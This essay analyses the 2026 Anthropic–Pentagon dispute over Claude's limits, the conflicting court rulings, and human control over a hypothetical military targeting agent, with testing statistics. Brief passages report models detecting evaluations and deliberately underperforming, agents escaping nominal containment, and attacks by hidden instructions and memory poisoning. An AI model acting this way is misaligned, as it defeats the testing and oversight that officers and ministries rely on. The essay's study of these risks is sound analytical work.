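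Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, it thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's conduct of operations. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic added that it had offered to help make such systems more reliable and that the department had not accepted. On surveillance, it mainly argued that the law was out of date, because AI can do things with information about Americans that existing statutes do not address. Better models could remove the objection about weapons but would probably strengthen the one about surveillance.

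A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD said the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide on the uses than about the uses themselves. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might be open to sabotage or manipulation. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

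Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions. The war on Iran began the next morning, while Claude was still part of Maven.

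The Pentagon made its formal designations under two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, a day after the date on the formal determination, when Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Three ways to limit a model

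The court arguments are easier to follow if Anthropic's three ways of limiting Claude are kept apart.

| Limit | What it does | Who can check or enforce it on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model refuse some tasks and follow a written set of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution | It works without enforcement, and the Pentagon can look for its effects in tests |
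| Monitoring | Scores requests for risk | Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the military version cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Commits the customer not to use the model in certain ways | The Pentagon can read it, but Anthropic cannot see whether anyone breaks it |

The dispute began over Anthropic's usage policy, which both sides could read but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If a headquarters had let Claude send strike orders, the company would have found out only if somebody told it. The policy was therefore a fairly weak safeguard. Much of the litigation, however, concerned training, which affects every answer the model gives and which the customer cannot fully inspect.

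Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale for the designation that Anthropic challenged in California. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence did not support this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government eventually stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivery, to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

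That worry is harder to dismiss, because running more tests will not expose a model that refuses tasks only when it detects signs of a real war that testers never reproduce. More tests do make it easier to catch a rare fault, such as the one in the software that mislabelled ambulances. The government offered no evidence that its own testing was inadequate, and the Northern District of California noted that testers already use prompts modelled on the intended missions.

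The same worry applies to every developer. OpenAI and xAI also decide how their models should respond to ambiguous orders, and the Pentagon cannot determine those decisions by inspecting the finished models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, but said that Anthropic differed from other developers because it had lost the government's trust.

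### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. But she also said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. The ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing a term without giving it a right to have its own terms accepted.

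A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). A different court was handling the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and had refused in April to suspend it. That court was reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

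The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the Act. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions on regulation.

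The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Act refers to "any person" while the other statute refers to an adversary. But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation while talking to a contractor, but the government identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Lin thought this was far from sabotage, while the appeals court considered it enough that the department could not be sure.

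The Act's definition of a supply-chain risk covers manipulation of a product throughout its life cycle, including its design, manufacturing, installation, operation, maintenance and retirement. Australia and the United Kingdom count human decisions at such stages as control over a weapon, while an American court accepted in this dispute that a supplier's influence over the product could be a security risk. The two views are compatible if "human control" has always meant control by the state that uses the weapon. The texts from Geneva do not say this explicitly, probably because their drafters were thinking of engineers who work to a ministry's specification. A company that trains a model for its own reasons exercises plenty of human control at the design stage, but the state has little part in it.

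Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had already objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors more uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

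The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling stands until the full court acts.

### A safeguard, a veto or a contract term

Anthropic's limit on weapons can be defended as a manufacturer's warning. If a company has tested a munition only in dry weather, it should tell the army, and the army would be foolish to ignore it. A model developer also sees failures across thousands of civilian customers that no ministry will see, so its warning rests partly on separate evidence, which layered systems of control often lack. But Anthropic wanted to prohibit a use, whereas the munition's maker only advises against one. The limit on surveillance was mostly a judgement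 about what the law ought to say, rather than a warning about reliability.

The government objects that nobody elected Anthropic. Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try a commander, but neither has authority over a company's board. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If a commander has to call a supplier during an attack, the supplier has taken over part of the decision. Anthropic replied in an early March statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that its limits concerned only "high-level usage areas". That is hard to reconcile with the call Michael described, although the call would have been a way to relax a limit, not to impose a new one.

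The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This concern is also relevant to people who like Anthropic's two limits. A developer with other values could use the same power to train a model that recommends strikes more readily than its customer wants, and the customer would find that tendency just as hard to detect.

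This is a good reason for a ministry to be careful about what it buys, but a weaker one for blacklisting a supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the department could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. The department answered that this would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' products. Dunbar's argument also depends on the department having other suppliers. Only a few companies make frontier models, and if all of them insisted on the same limits, they would in effect be making military policy.

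A contract can set both the company's limits and the state's powers, on terms that each side can read, dispute and reject. But outsiders usually cannot see those terms, which last only as long as both parties want them to. Hegseth's January memorandum also leaves little to negotiate, since officials must insist on "any lawful use".

The word "lawful" places only a loose limit on autonomous weapons, because the United States holds that IHL does not require human control, and Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that accepts the clause therefore lets its customer decide, almost entirely, how much a person must do. The customer may be the right one to decide, since the duties under IHL fall on the people who plan and order attacks. But to decide well, the department has to know enough about the model, including what it does badly, and permission to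 use the model for everything does not provide that information. The contract would also need to cover training records, known failures and notice of new versions. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Pentagon's approach to acquiring rights in AI systems "a conflicted strategy pursued by threats and punitive measures", which seems unlikely to make companies more willing to share what they know.

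### What other developers allow

Most large American developers have relaxed their public limits on military work. OpenAI deleted a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, but still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons. Meta's standard terms for its Llama models prohibit military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

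OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. In an internal message, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He apologised after the message leaked.

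Although the two companies' limits sound alike, OpenAI's depends on the Pentagon's rules, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same if those rules had changed. The standard in Directive 3000.09 is human judgement, so it is unclear when departmental policy "requires human control" at all. If the revised directive drops the phrase about judgement, OpenAI's clause could narrow without OpenAI's agreement. But OpenAI's arrangement keeps the decision with officials who answer to Congress, which is what the government said it wanted from Anthropic.

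Neither clause helps much if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the model. The practical difference would appear in a dispute. An official who wanted to give Claude the power to launch strikes would have had to break or renegotiate a contract, and either would have left a trace.

### Who has duties, and to whom

Each of the texts on human control addresses states, or officials within one state. None gives Anthropic or OpenAI a duty of its own, and each affects a developer only through what those officials do.

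| Text | Whom it addresses | What can reach a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guiding principles and 2026 CCW elements | States | Nothing directly |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | A demand for auditable methods, if a ministry makes it |
| Australia's 2026 settings | Defence personnel | The terms that Defence negotiates |
| UK directive JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff | Requests for evidence about the product and its data |
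| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Tests and reviews of a weapon that contains the model |
| Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum | Pentagon officials | The "any lawful use" clause |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Heads of US agencies | Exclusion from contracts |

The last two rows had immediate consequences for Anthropic. One gives the state more freedom to use the model, and the other lets it remove the supplier. Neither concerns how well a person controls a weapon. The Political Declaration's measure on auditing would have let the Pentagon learn more about Claude's training, but it played no visible part in the dispute.

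Procurement is the most direct way to create the missing duties. A ministry can make delivery depend on test records, or refuse a model whose maker will not explain a known weakness. But bargaining power varies between ministries. The Pentagon could offer $200 million and still failed to get the terms it wanted. A smaller defence ministry that buys the same model through an integrator may never speak to the developer.

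A legislature could go further and require any company that supplies models to the armed forces to keep training records and report serious failures. The Defense Production Act shows that national law can reach a developer, but Hegseth proposed using it to remove restrictions, not to obtain evidence. Criminal law has a narrower reach within companies. It can apply to individuals who knowingly help commit a war crime, but an engineer's everyday choices about training data are far removed from that.

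Export rules matter most to allies. A government can refuse to let a company supply a foreign army, or attach conditions to a licence, so an Australian or British force that relies on an American model may need consent from both the US government and the developer. These rules control who receives the model but give the buyer no say in how the company trained it. An Australian Accountable Officer who wants to know why the model ranks one vehicle above another would still have to ask the company.

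## A general-purpose agent taken through the life cycle, step by step

Suppose a defence ministry licenses a language model from a company whose customers mostly use it for office work and programming. A defence software firm, the integrator, connects the model to the army's intelligence reports and drones, and a brigade uses the resulting agent in combat. The agent reads patrol reports, intercepted radio messages and descriptions of drone video. It keeps a map of enemy vehicles, proposes targets and assigns drones. It may send an unarmed drone to look at something without approval. For an armed drone, it drafts the order, and an officer at brigade headquarters approves or rejects it. On a busy day the officer sees 200 of these drafts.

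A drone crew reports a possible rocket launcher at a sawmill. An hour later the brigade's intelligence summary repeats the report in different words. The agent counts the summary as a second source, writes that two sources confirm a launcher, and proposes a strike on what is actually a timber lorry. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a civilian equivalent in which software retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed by itself.

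The table takes this imaginary agent through Australia's nine stages. A stage "works" if staff can do what it requires with their normal powers and evidence. It "works with changes" if they first have to alter the contract, the software or their own procedures. It "fails" if nothing the ministry does at that stage provides the intended control. The British requirements come from JSP 936 and the standard of context-appropriate human involvement. The letters refer to the measures in the Political Declaration.

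| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | What the UK would ask | What the Declaration would ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Ministers, officials, lawyers | The army's needs, the law | Where people are involved, who is accountable | Well-defined uses (H) | Works |
| 2. Design and development | The developer (model), the integrator (agent) | The developer's training records, the integrator's design | The origin of the training data | Methods and data that defence staff can audit (F) | Fails for the model, works for the integrator's part |
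| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Ministry testers, lawyers | Trials | Performance targets for each context | Rigorous tests within the defined uses (I) | Works with changes for a few fixed uses, fails for open-ended ones |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The officer who receives the agent | Test results, what the developer discloses | That the officer understands and accepts the risk | Users who know the agent's limits (G) | Works with changes |
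| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Operational planners | The certificate, intelligence on the theatre | A new look if the context has changed | A planned use that testers have covered (H, I) | Works with changes |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Planners, lawyers, technical staff | Maps, test results | Limits on area, time and function | Safeguards against failure (J) | Works |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Unit commanders, instructors | Rehearsals | Suitably qualified people | Training against automation bias (G) | Works with changes |
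| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | The commander, legal adviser and approving officer | The proposal, its sources, the current situation | Judgement suited to this situation | Appropriate care (E) | Works if the officer has time to check |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Analysts, investigators | Logs, video of the strike | Investigations and updates | A response to unintended behaviour (J) | Works with changes |

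### Policy and design

Ministers can make the stage one decisions for this agent much as they would for a missile. They might decide that it may propose vehicles as targets but not people, and that an officer must approve every armed drone. But a missile built to attack tanks can do little else, whereas the model can do far more than the ministers' list allows, so the list only restricts how staff may use it.

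Stage two normally follows from stage one, but here the company had finished training the model before the ministry asked for anything. Suppose the company had trained the model to write short, confident summaries that merge overlapping documents, because its civilian users liked them. That training helps a sales team with five versions of the same memo, but it also makes the mistake at the sawmill more likely.

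Those engineers influenced a military strike, but it would be odd to say they exercised human control over it. Control implies that somebody intends the result, or at least watches for it, and these engineers were thinking about memos. The life-cycle account counts design decisions as control because a munition's designers know they are designing a munition. The Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva raised the military conversion of civilian technology with the GGE in 2017, but Australia's list of stages, published two years later, has no separate stage for it.

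Measure F of the Political Declaration and JSP 936 both call for records at this stage. Good records might reveal the preference for merged summaries. The ministry could then choose another model, but it could not change a decision the company made two years ago. The ministry's only real design decision about the model is which one to buy, and it can choose only from the models on offer.

The integrator's work fits the stage much better, because its engineers know what the agent is for. They can make the agent cite the original report behind every claim, write ordinary software that detects copied reports, and withhold tools the agent does not need. Devitt and Copeland describe an Australian document suited to this purpose, the Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan. A contractor on a larger project would write one if an assessment put the ethical risk above a certain threshold. Devitt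 and Copeland also want Defence to tell industry its legal and ethical requirements before procurement starts, so that developers can design for them. An integrator that depends on defence contracts would probably do so, but a model developer with a vast civilian market has less reason to.

The ministry could also pay for further training on military examples, which would make it the designer of a final stage of training that builds on the company's work. If the examples include copied reports, the agent should merge them less often, but only tests can establish whether it goes back to merging them when the reports look unfamiliar.

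### Testing: 3,000 trials for one use

Suppose the ministry wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposals to name a wrong target. No rule sets this figure, but it isn't overly strict, since at 200 proposals a day it would still allow a wrong one about every five days.

The testers run the agent on cases whose answers they know. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. They want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that an agent with a failure rate at the limit would rarely pass. That requires about ln 20 ÷ 0.001 trials, or roughly 3,000. More generally, since ln 20 is about 3, the testers can be 95% confident after *n* trials without a failure that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

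Small demonstrations prove very little by this standard. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, calculates that 20 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 trials with a rate of up to 5.8%. An agent that performs perfectly in 20 demonstrations for a military buyer may therefore still fail one time in eight.

| What the testers want to show | Trials needed, all without failure |
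|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100, for one use | About 300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000, for one use | About 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000, for each of 20 uses | About 60,000 |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 20 results together | About 120,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 uses in each of five settings, such as forest or town | About 300,000 |

The figure of 120,000 trials accounts for the chance that some uses pass by luck. If all 20 uses had failure rates exactly at the limit, each would have a 5% chance of passing, so on average one would pass by luck. To keep the chance of any such pass below 5%, the testers must cut the chance for each use to 0.25%, which takes about 6,000 trials per use.

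A good agent may well fail such a test. One whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure in about 4,700 trials, or two in about 6,300. For a much looser target, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

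The work is laborious but possible. If an analyst takes ten minutes to judge each answer, 60,000 trials take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. Software can score some of the trials, such as those that test whether the agent finds a vehicle the testers put in the data.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The trials have to be independent. If the testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 trials but perhaps little more than 30 independent ones, and 30 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. *Physical AI* warns that trials with the same setup or operator may be correlated in this way. The ministry would learn more from testing new places, units and kinds of report than from rewording the same scenarios.

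The testers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter scoring rule raises the measured failure rate even when the model hasn't changed. If the vehicle at the sawmill had been a launcher, a tester who checked only the target would have passed the agent, even though it had invented the second source. Pan and colleagues would rightly count that as a failure of reasoning, because an agent that invents evidence may mistake the next lorry for a launcher.

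An enemy can raise the agent's failure rate, which the formula treats as a fixed property of the agent in its surroundings, like the failure rate of a fuse. For example, an enemy who discovers that repetition persuades the agent can send the same false radio message from three transmitters. Pan and colleagues list other methods, including hidden instructions in documents and false entries in an agent's stored memory. A failure rate measured on honest reports therefore does not predict how often the agent will fail when an enemy chooses the reports to cause failures.

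All of this also depends on a list of uses. The Declaration's measure on well-defined uses and Australia's requirement of "well-defined use cases" both assume that one exists. The ministry can write 20 entries, such as "match intercepted messages to known vehicles" or "list bridges that can carry a tank". But a staff officer might then ask the agent where it would hide an artillery battery in a particular valley. The list doesn't include that request, even though the army wanted a general-purpose agent for requests like it.

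The testers might give up on testing each use separately and sample 3,000 requests from everything the brigade is likely to ask. This would take much less testing, but it would only establish the average error rate. If one kind of request, such as proposals to strike, makes up 1% of the work and the agent gets one in twelve of those wrong, it can still meet an average of 1 error in 1,000 by doing the rest perfectly.

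Tests aimed at a suspected weakness can take far fewer attempts than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustrative example from Kaur, a skilled tester provokes a failure in 90% of attempts on a bad model and in 10% of attempts on a good one. A single attempt that provokes no failure then cuts the odds that the model is bad to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide as much evidence, if the bad model failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the good one on 1 in 2,000. Testing the brigade's agent this way means deliberately feeding it copied reports. But the testers must first suspect that copied reports are a problem, and the people most likely to know are at the company that trained the model.

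### How reliable current agents are

The best recent measurements of agent reliability come from civilian tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant tasks, which involved searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail in 20% of cases.

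Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved slightly, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Consistency was low for every model. The researchers scored it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Most models still performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Two officers in a brigade who ask the same question in different words might therefore get different targets.

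Recent models broke the rules of the task less often, and their stated confidence matched their results more closely. But on the general tasks, their confidence scores had not become noticeably better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. An approving officer needs that distinction, because a confidence score is useful mainly for deciding which proposals to check.

The study covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and excludes deliberate attacks. Developers have released stronger models since. These results can't be used to estimate a military failure rate, but they give a ministry good reason to run each trial more than once and not to infer reliability from a model's rising scores.

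### When the model can tell that it is being tested

More trials add little if the model behaves differently in a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for tests, Kaur explains, testers can learn only what that policy reveals, however many tests they combine. Sixty thousand good answers might then show only how the model behaves in tests.

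Military trials are easy for an agent to recognise because the place names come from a well-known training area, the enemy has an invented name, and nobody reports any dead. The ministry would do better to run the agent on the brigade's live reports for several weeks, without acting on its proposals, than to make its test data more realistic. The agent would have few clues that it was in a trial, and analysts would compare its proposals with what patrols and drones later found.

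Ordinary testing is still useful despite this danger, because a model that habitually merges sources will also merge them in a trial. Recognising the trial matters for behaviour that depends on what the model infers about its situation, such as refusing an order or working around a restriction. Tests can rule out most common faults in a fixed task, but they give much weaker evidence about this kind of behaviour.

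### Handover: accepting a risk that others created

At stage four, an officer brings the agent into service and accepts its risks. The Australian Department of Defence requires a written handover between Accountable Officers. This works for every transfer except the first one involving the model, because no Defence official was accountable for the model before the purchase. The person who knows its weaknesses is a company employee, who has no duty to write them down for the army.

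People often accept risks they neither created nor fully understand. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. People who accept such risks need good evidence about the use they have in mind. Kaur recalls that regulators once treated a lack of reported harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led them to demand trials large enough to detect the harm.

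An officer could accept the agent on the same basis for a narrow task. If it only sorts vehicle reports by district and has passed 3,000 independent trials, the officer does not need the training data, because the ministry has measured the risk itself. If the brigade may use the agent more freely, those trials cover a smaller share of its behaviour, and the officer depends more on the developer.

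The ministry should concentrate on what only the developer can tell it. The history of failures among civilian customers is probably the most valuable information. A report that forty customers complained about merged sources means little unless the developer also says whether customers had read 4,000 summaries or 40 million. Pan and colleagues note that reports of AI incidents usually lack such a denominator. The officer also needs to know which answers the developer rewarded in training, for example whether it rewarded a complete answer over an honest "I don't know". The developer should disclose how long it will keep this version available and any signs that the model recognised its tests.

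The ministry can find out much else for itself. For example, it can test whether the model understands a local dialect without knowing how many pages in that dialect the developer collected. Asking for the complete training records would probably start a long argument about trade secrets, and few armies have the staff to read them. The shorter list is easier to get and more useful, although a parliament or court investigating a strike that went wrong might later want the complete records.

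If the developer refuses even the short list, the officer can restrict the agent to uses that the ministry has tested, or can reject it, which JSP 936 would require if too much uncertainty remained. Signing anyway would establish who is accountable but not what that person had accepted. The stage therefore needs changes, and the duty to disclose has to be in the contract before the ministry pays. By the time the officer receives the agent, he or she has nothing to bargain with.

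### In the brigade

Planners can select a missile by name, but for the agent they have to specify the model version, the integrator's standing instructions, the tools and the data sources. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about one configuration may no longer apply once any of these changes. If the brigade moves to a region where people speak another language, or connects a new type of drone, the planners at stage five may be selecting an agent that nobody has tested. The certificate should list the tested configuration so that they can notice any difference.

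Stage six suits the agent well. Planners can confine it to one district until dusk, limit it to six armed drones, and keep those drones away from the clinic. The planners should not rely on the model to obey these limits. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents got past their nominal containment, and recommend checking each action with separate software that the agent cannot alter. They also cite experiments in which violations of authority increased as agents passed work down a chain of other agents. If the brigade's agent delegates drone assignments this way, the software should compare every order with the planners' original limits, not the last agent's summary of them.

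At stage seven, instructors can mix copied reports into a rehearsal and count how many of the resulting proposals the officers catch. Sanders writes that one of the real tests of Australia's scheme is whether operators truly understand a system's limits in a novel situation. The rehearsal may establish this where a lecture on automation bias will not, provided the instructors use the version of the agent that the brigade will take with it.

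The commander's orders at stage eight could have saved the lorry driver. Sanders expects rules of engagement and targeting directives to become more detailed, for example by naming the AI tools that staff may rely on at each step of targeting. A directive could require the approving officer to open the original reports whenever the agent presents sources as confirming each other. With 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift, the officer has 3.6 minutes for each, which is enough to read two short reports and notice that one copies the other. If the 200 arrive in two hours, the officer has only 36 seconds for each, which is not enough, so the commander has to slow the agent down or assign more officers.

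The integrator may offer a second agent to check the first, but it is a poor substitute for the officer if it runs on the same model and reads the same reports. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend strongly to fail together, and that an extra stage with no new information only reprocesses the old evidence. Sending one of the unarmed drones to photograph the sawmill would be a much better check.

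After the strike, investigators need a log that connects the proposal to the reports the agent read, the tools it used, the version that was running and the officer's decision. Devitt and Copeland want armed forces to be able to "rewind" a decision like this. Analysts could then find the copied report within a day, the integrator could improve its software, and instructors could add the case to their course. In Australia's scheme, lessons can go back to any earlier stage, but the lesson about the model has to reach a company that may lack the clearance to read it and a contract to act on it. The ministry should therefore agree in advance on a way to describe faults without revealing the operation.

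### Why an army might not need to design its agents

An army has all the same means of control over a general-purpose agent as it has over its soldiers, whom it also did not design. It cannot audit recruits' upbringing, so it observes them for a few months and then controls them through orders, supervision, limits on their weapons and investigations when something goes wrong. With the agent, the state sets the area, hours and permissions, the commander gives the orders, and investigators review the results. None of this needs the developer's help, and international humanitarian law places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks.

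In some respects the agent is easier to control than a recruit. Testers can put it through the same situation 3,000 times, record everything it does, and withdraw a permission within seconds. On this view the missing design stage is only a nuisance, because the later stages always provided most of the control.

This argument is largely right about the limits. If the agent may use only six armed drones, it cannot cause more than six wrong strikes, whatever its training. But a limit does not help the agent choose correctly within the permitted area, and the sawmill was inside the district. The comparison with soldiers is less convincing, because commanders have a lifetime's experience of how tired or frightened people make mistakes, and different people make different mistakes. If 30 brigades use the same model, all 30 may accept the same kind of false confirmation in the same week.

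How far the later stages can compensate therefore depends on the worst the agent could do within its limits. An agent that only sends unarmed drones can waste fuel and reveal where the brigade is looking, and ordinary military controls are probably enough for that. An agent that proposes strikes needs an officer with the time and the sources to disagree. If the agent launched the armed drones itself, control would depend almost entirely on the tests and the limits. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction for civilian work, where an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

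### Four remedies

The easiest improvement is to get access to the developer's test results. The scores are of limited use, because the developer tested civilian tasks and chose what to count as a failure. The ministry should also ask for the transcripts, so that its own analysts can rescore them. A summary that the developer marked as correct may contain the invented second source. The transcripts cannot replace the ministry's own trials, but they can help analysts decide which faults to test for.

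Supplier updates would undo much of the ministry's work, since evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. The obvious answer is version locking, in which the ministry keeps the exact model it tested until it chooses to replace it. This works if the ministry holds a copy on its own computers, but much less well if the company runs the model, because the ministry must then rely on the company's promise not to change it. Locking also leaves the brigade with the old version's faults and security weaknesses while its enemy studies them, and the developer will eventually stop supporting that version. The contract therefore needs to guarantee a minimum period of support and allow urgent repairs, provided the repaired version is tested before anyone uses it to propose strikes.

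A narrow licence would permit only listed uses. Suppliers have proposed such limits for their own reasons, but a ministry can impose one on itself, which avoids any argument about a company's veto. Permitting three uses instead of 20 cuts the basic testing burden from 60,000 trials to 9,000. Officers will not keep to a written rule during a battle if the screen still has an empty box for any question, so the integrator could replace the box with three forms, one for each task. The army would lose much of what it paid for, and some officers would no doubt use a civilian chatbot on their phones instead. The loss still seems worth accepting for proposals to strike, but not for weather summaries.

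Fresh review after changes is the hardest remedy to carry out honestly, because a small repeat test looks more reassuring than it is. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method for retesting agents, gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 trials. Its pass rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. A quick test can reveal that an update has badly damaged the agent, but it can't show that the failure rate is still below 1 in 1,000.

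The ministry should at least decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A new map symbol might need an afternoon of testing, while a new model needs the full set of trials and another legal review. If the ministry can run 60,000 trials a year, it can adopt one new model a year and retest all 20 uses. Adopting a new model every month would leave 5,000 trials for each, enough to retest only one use.
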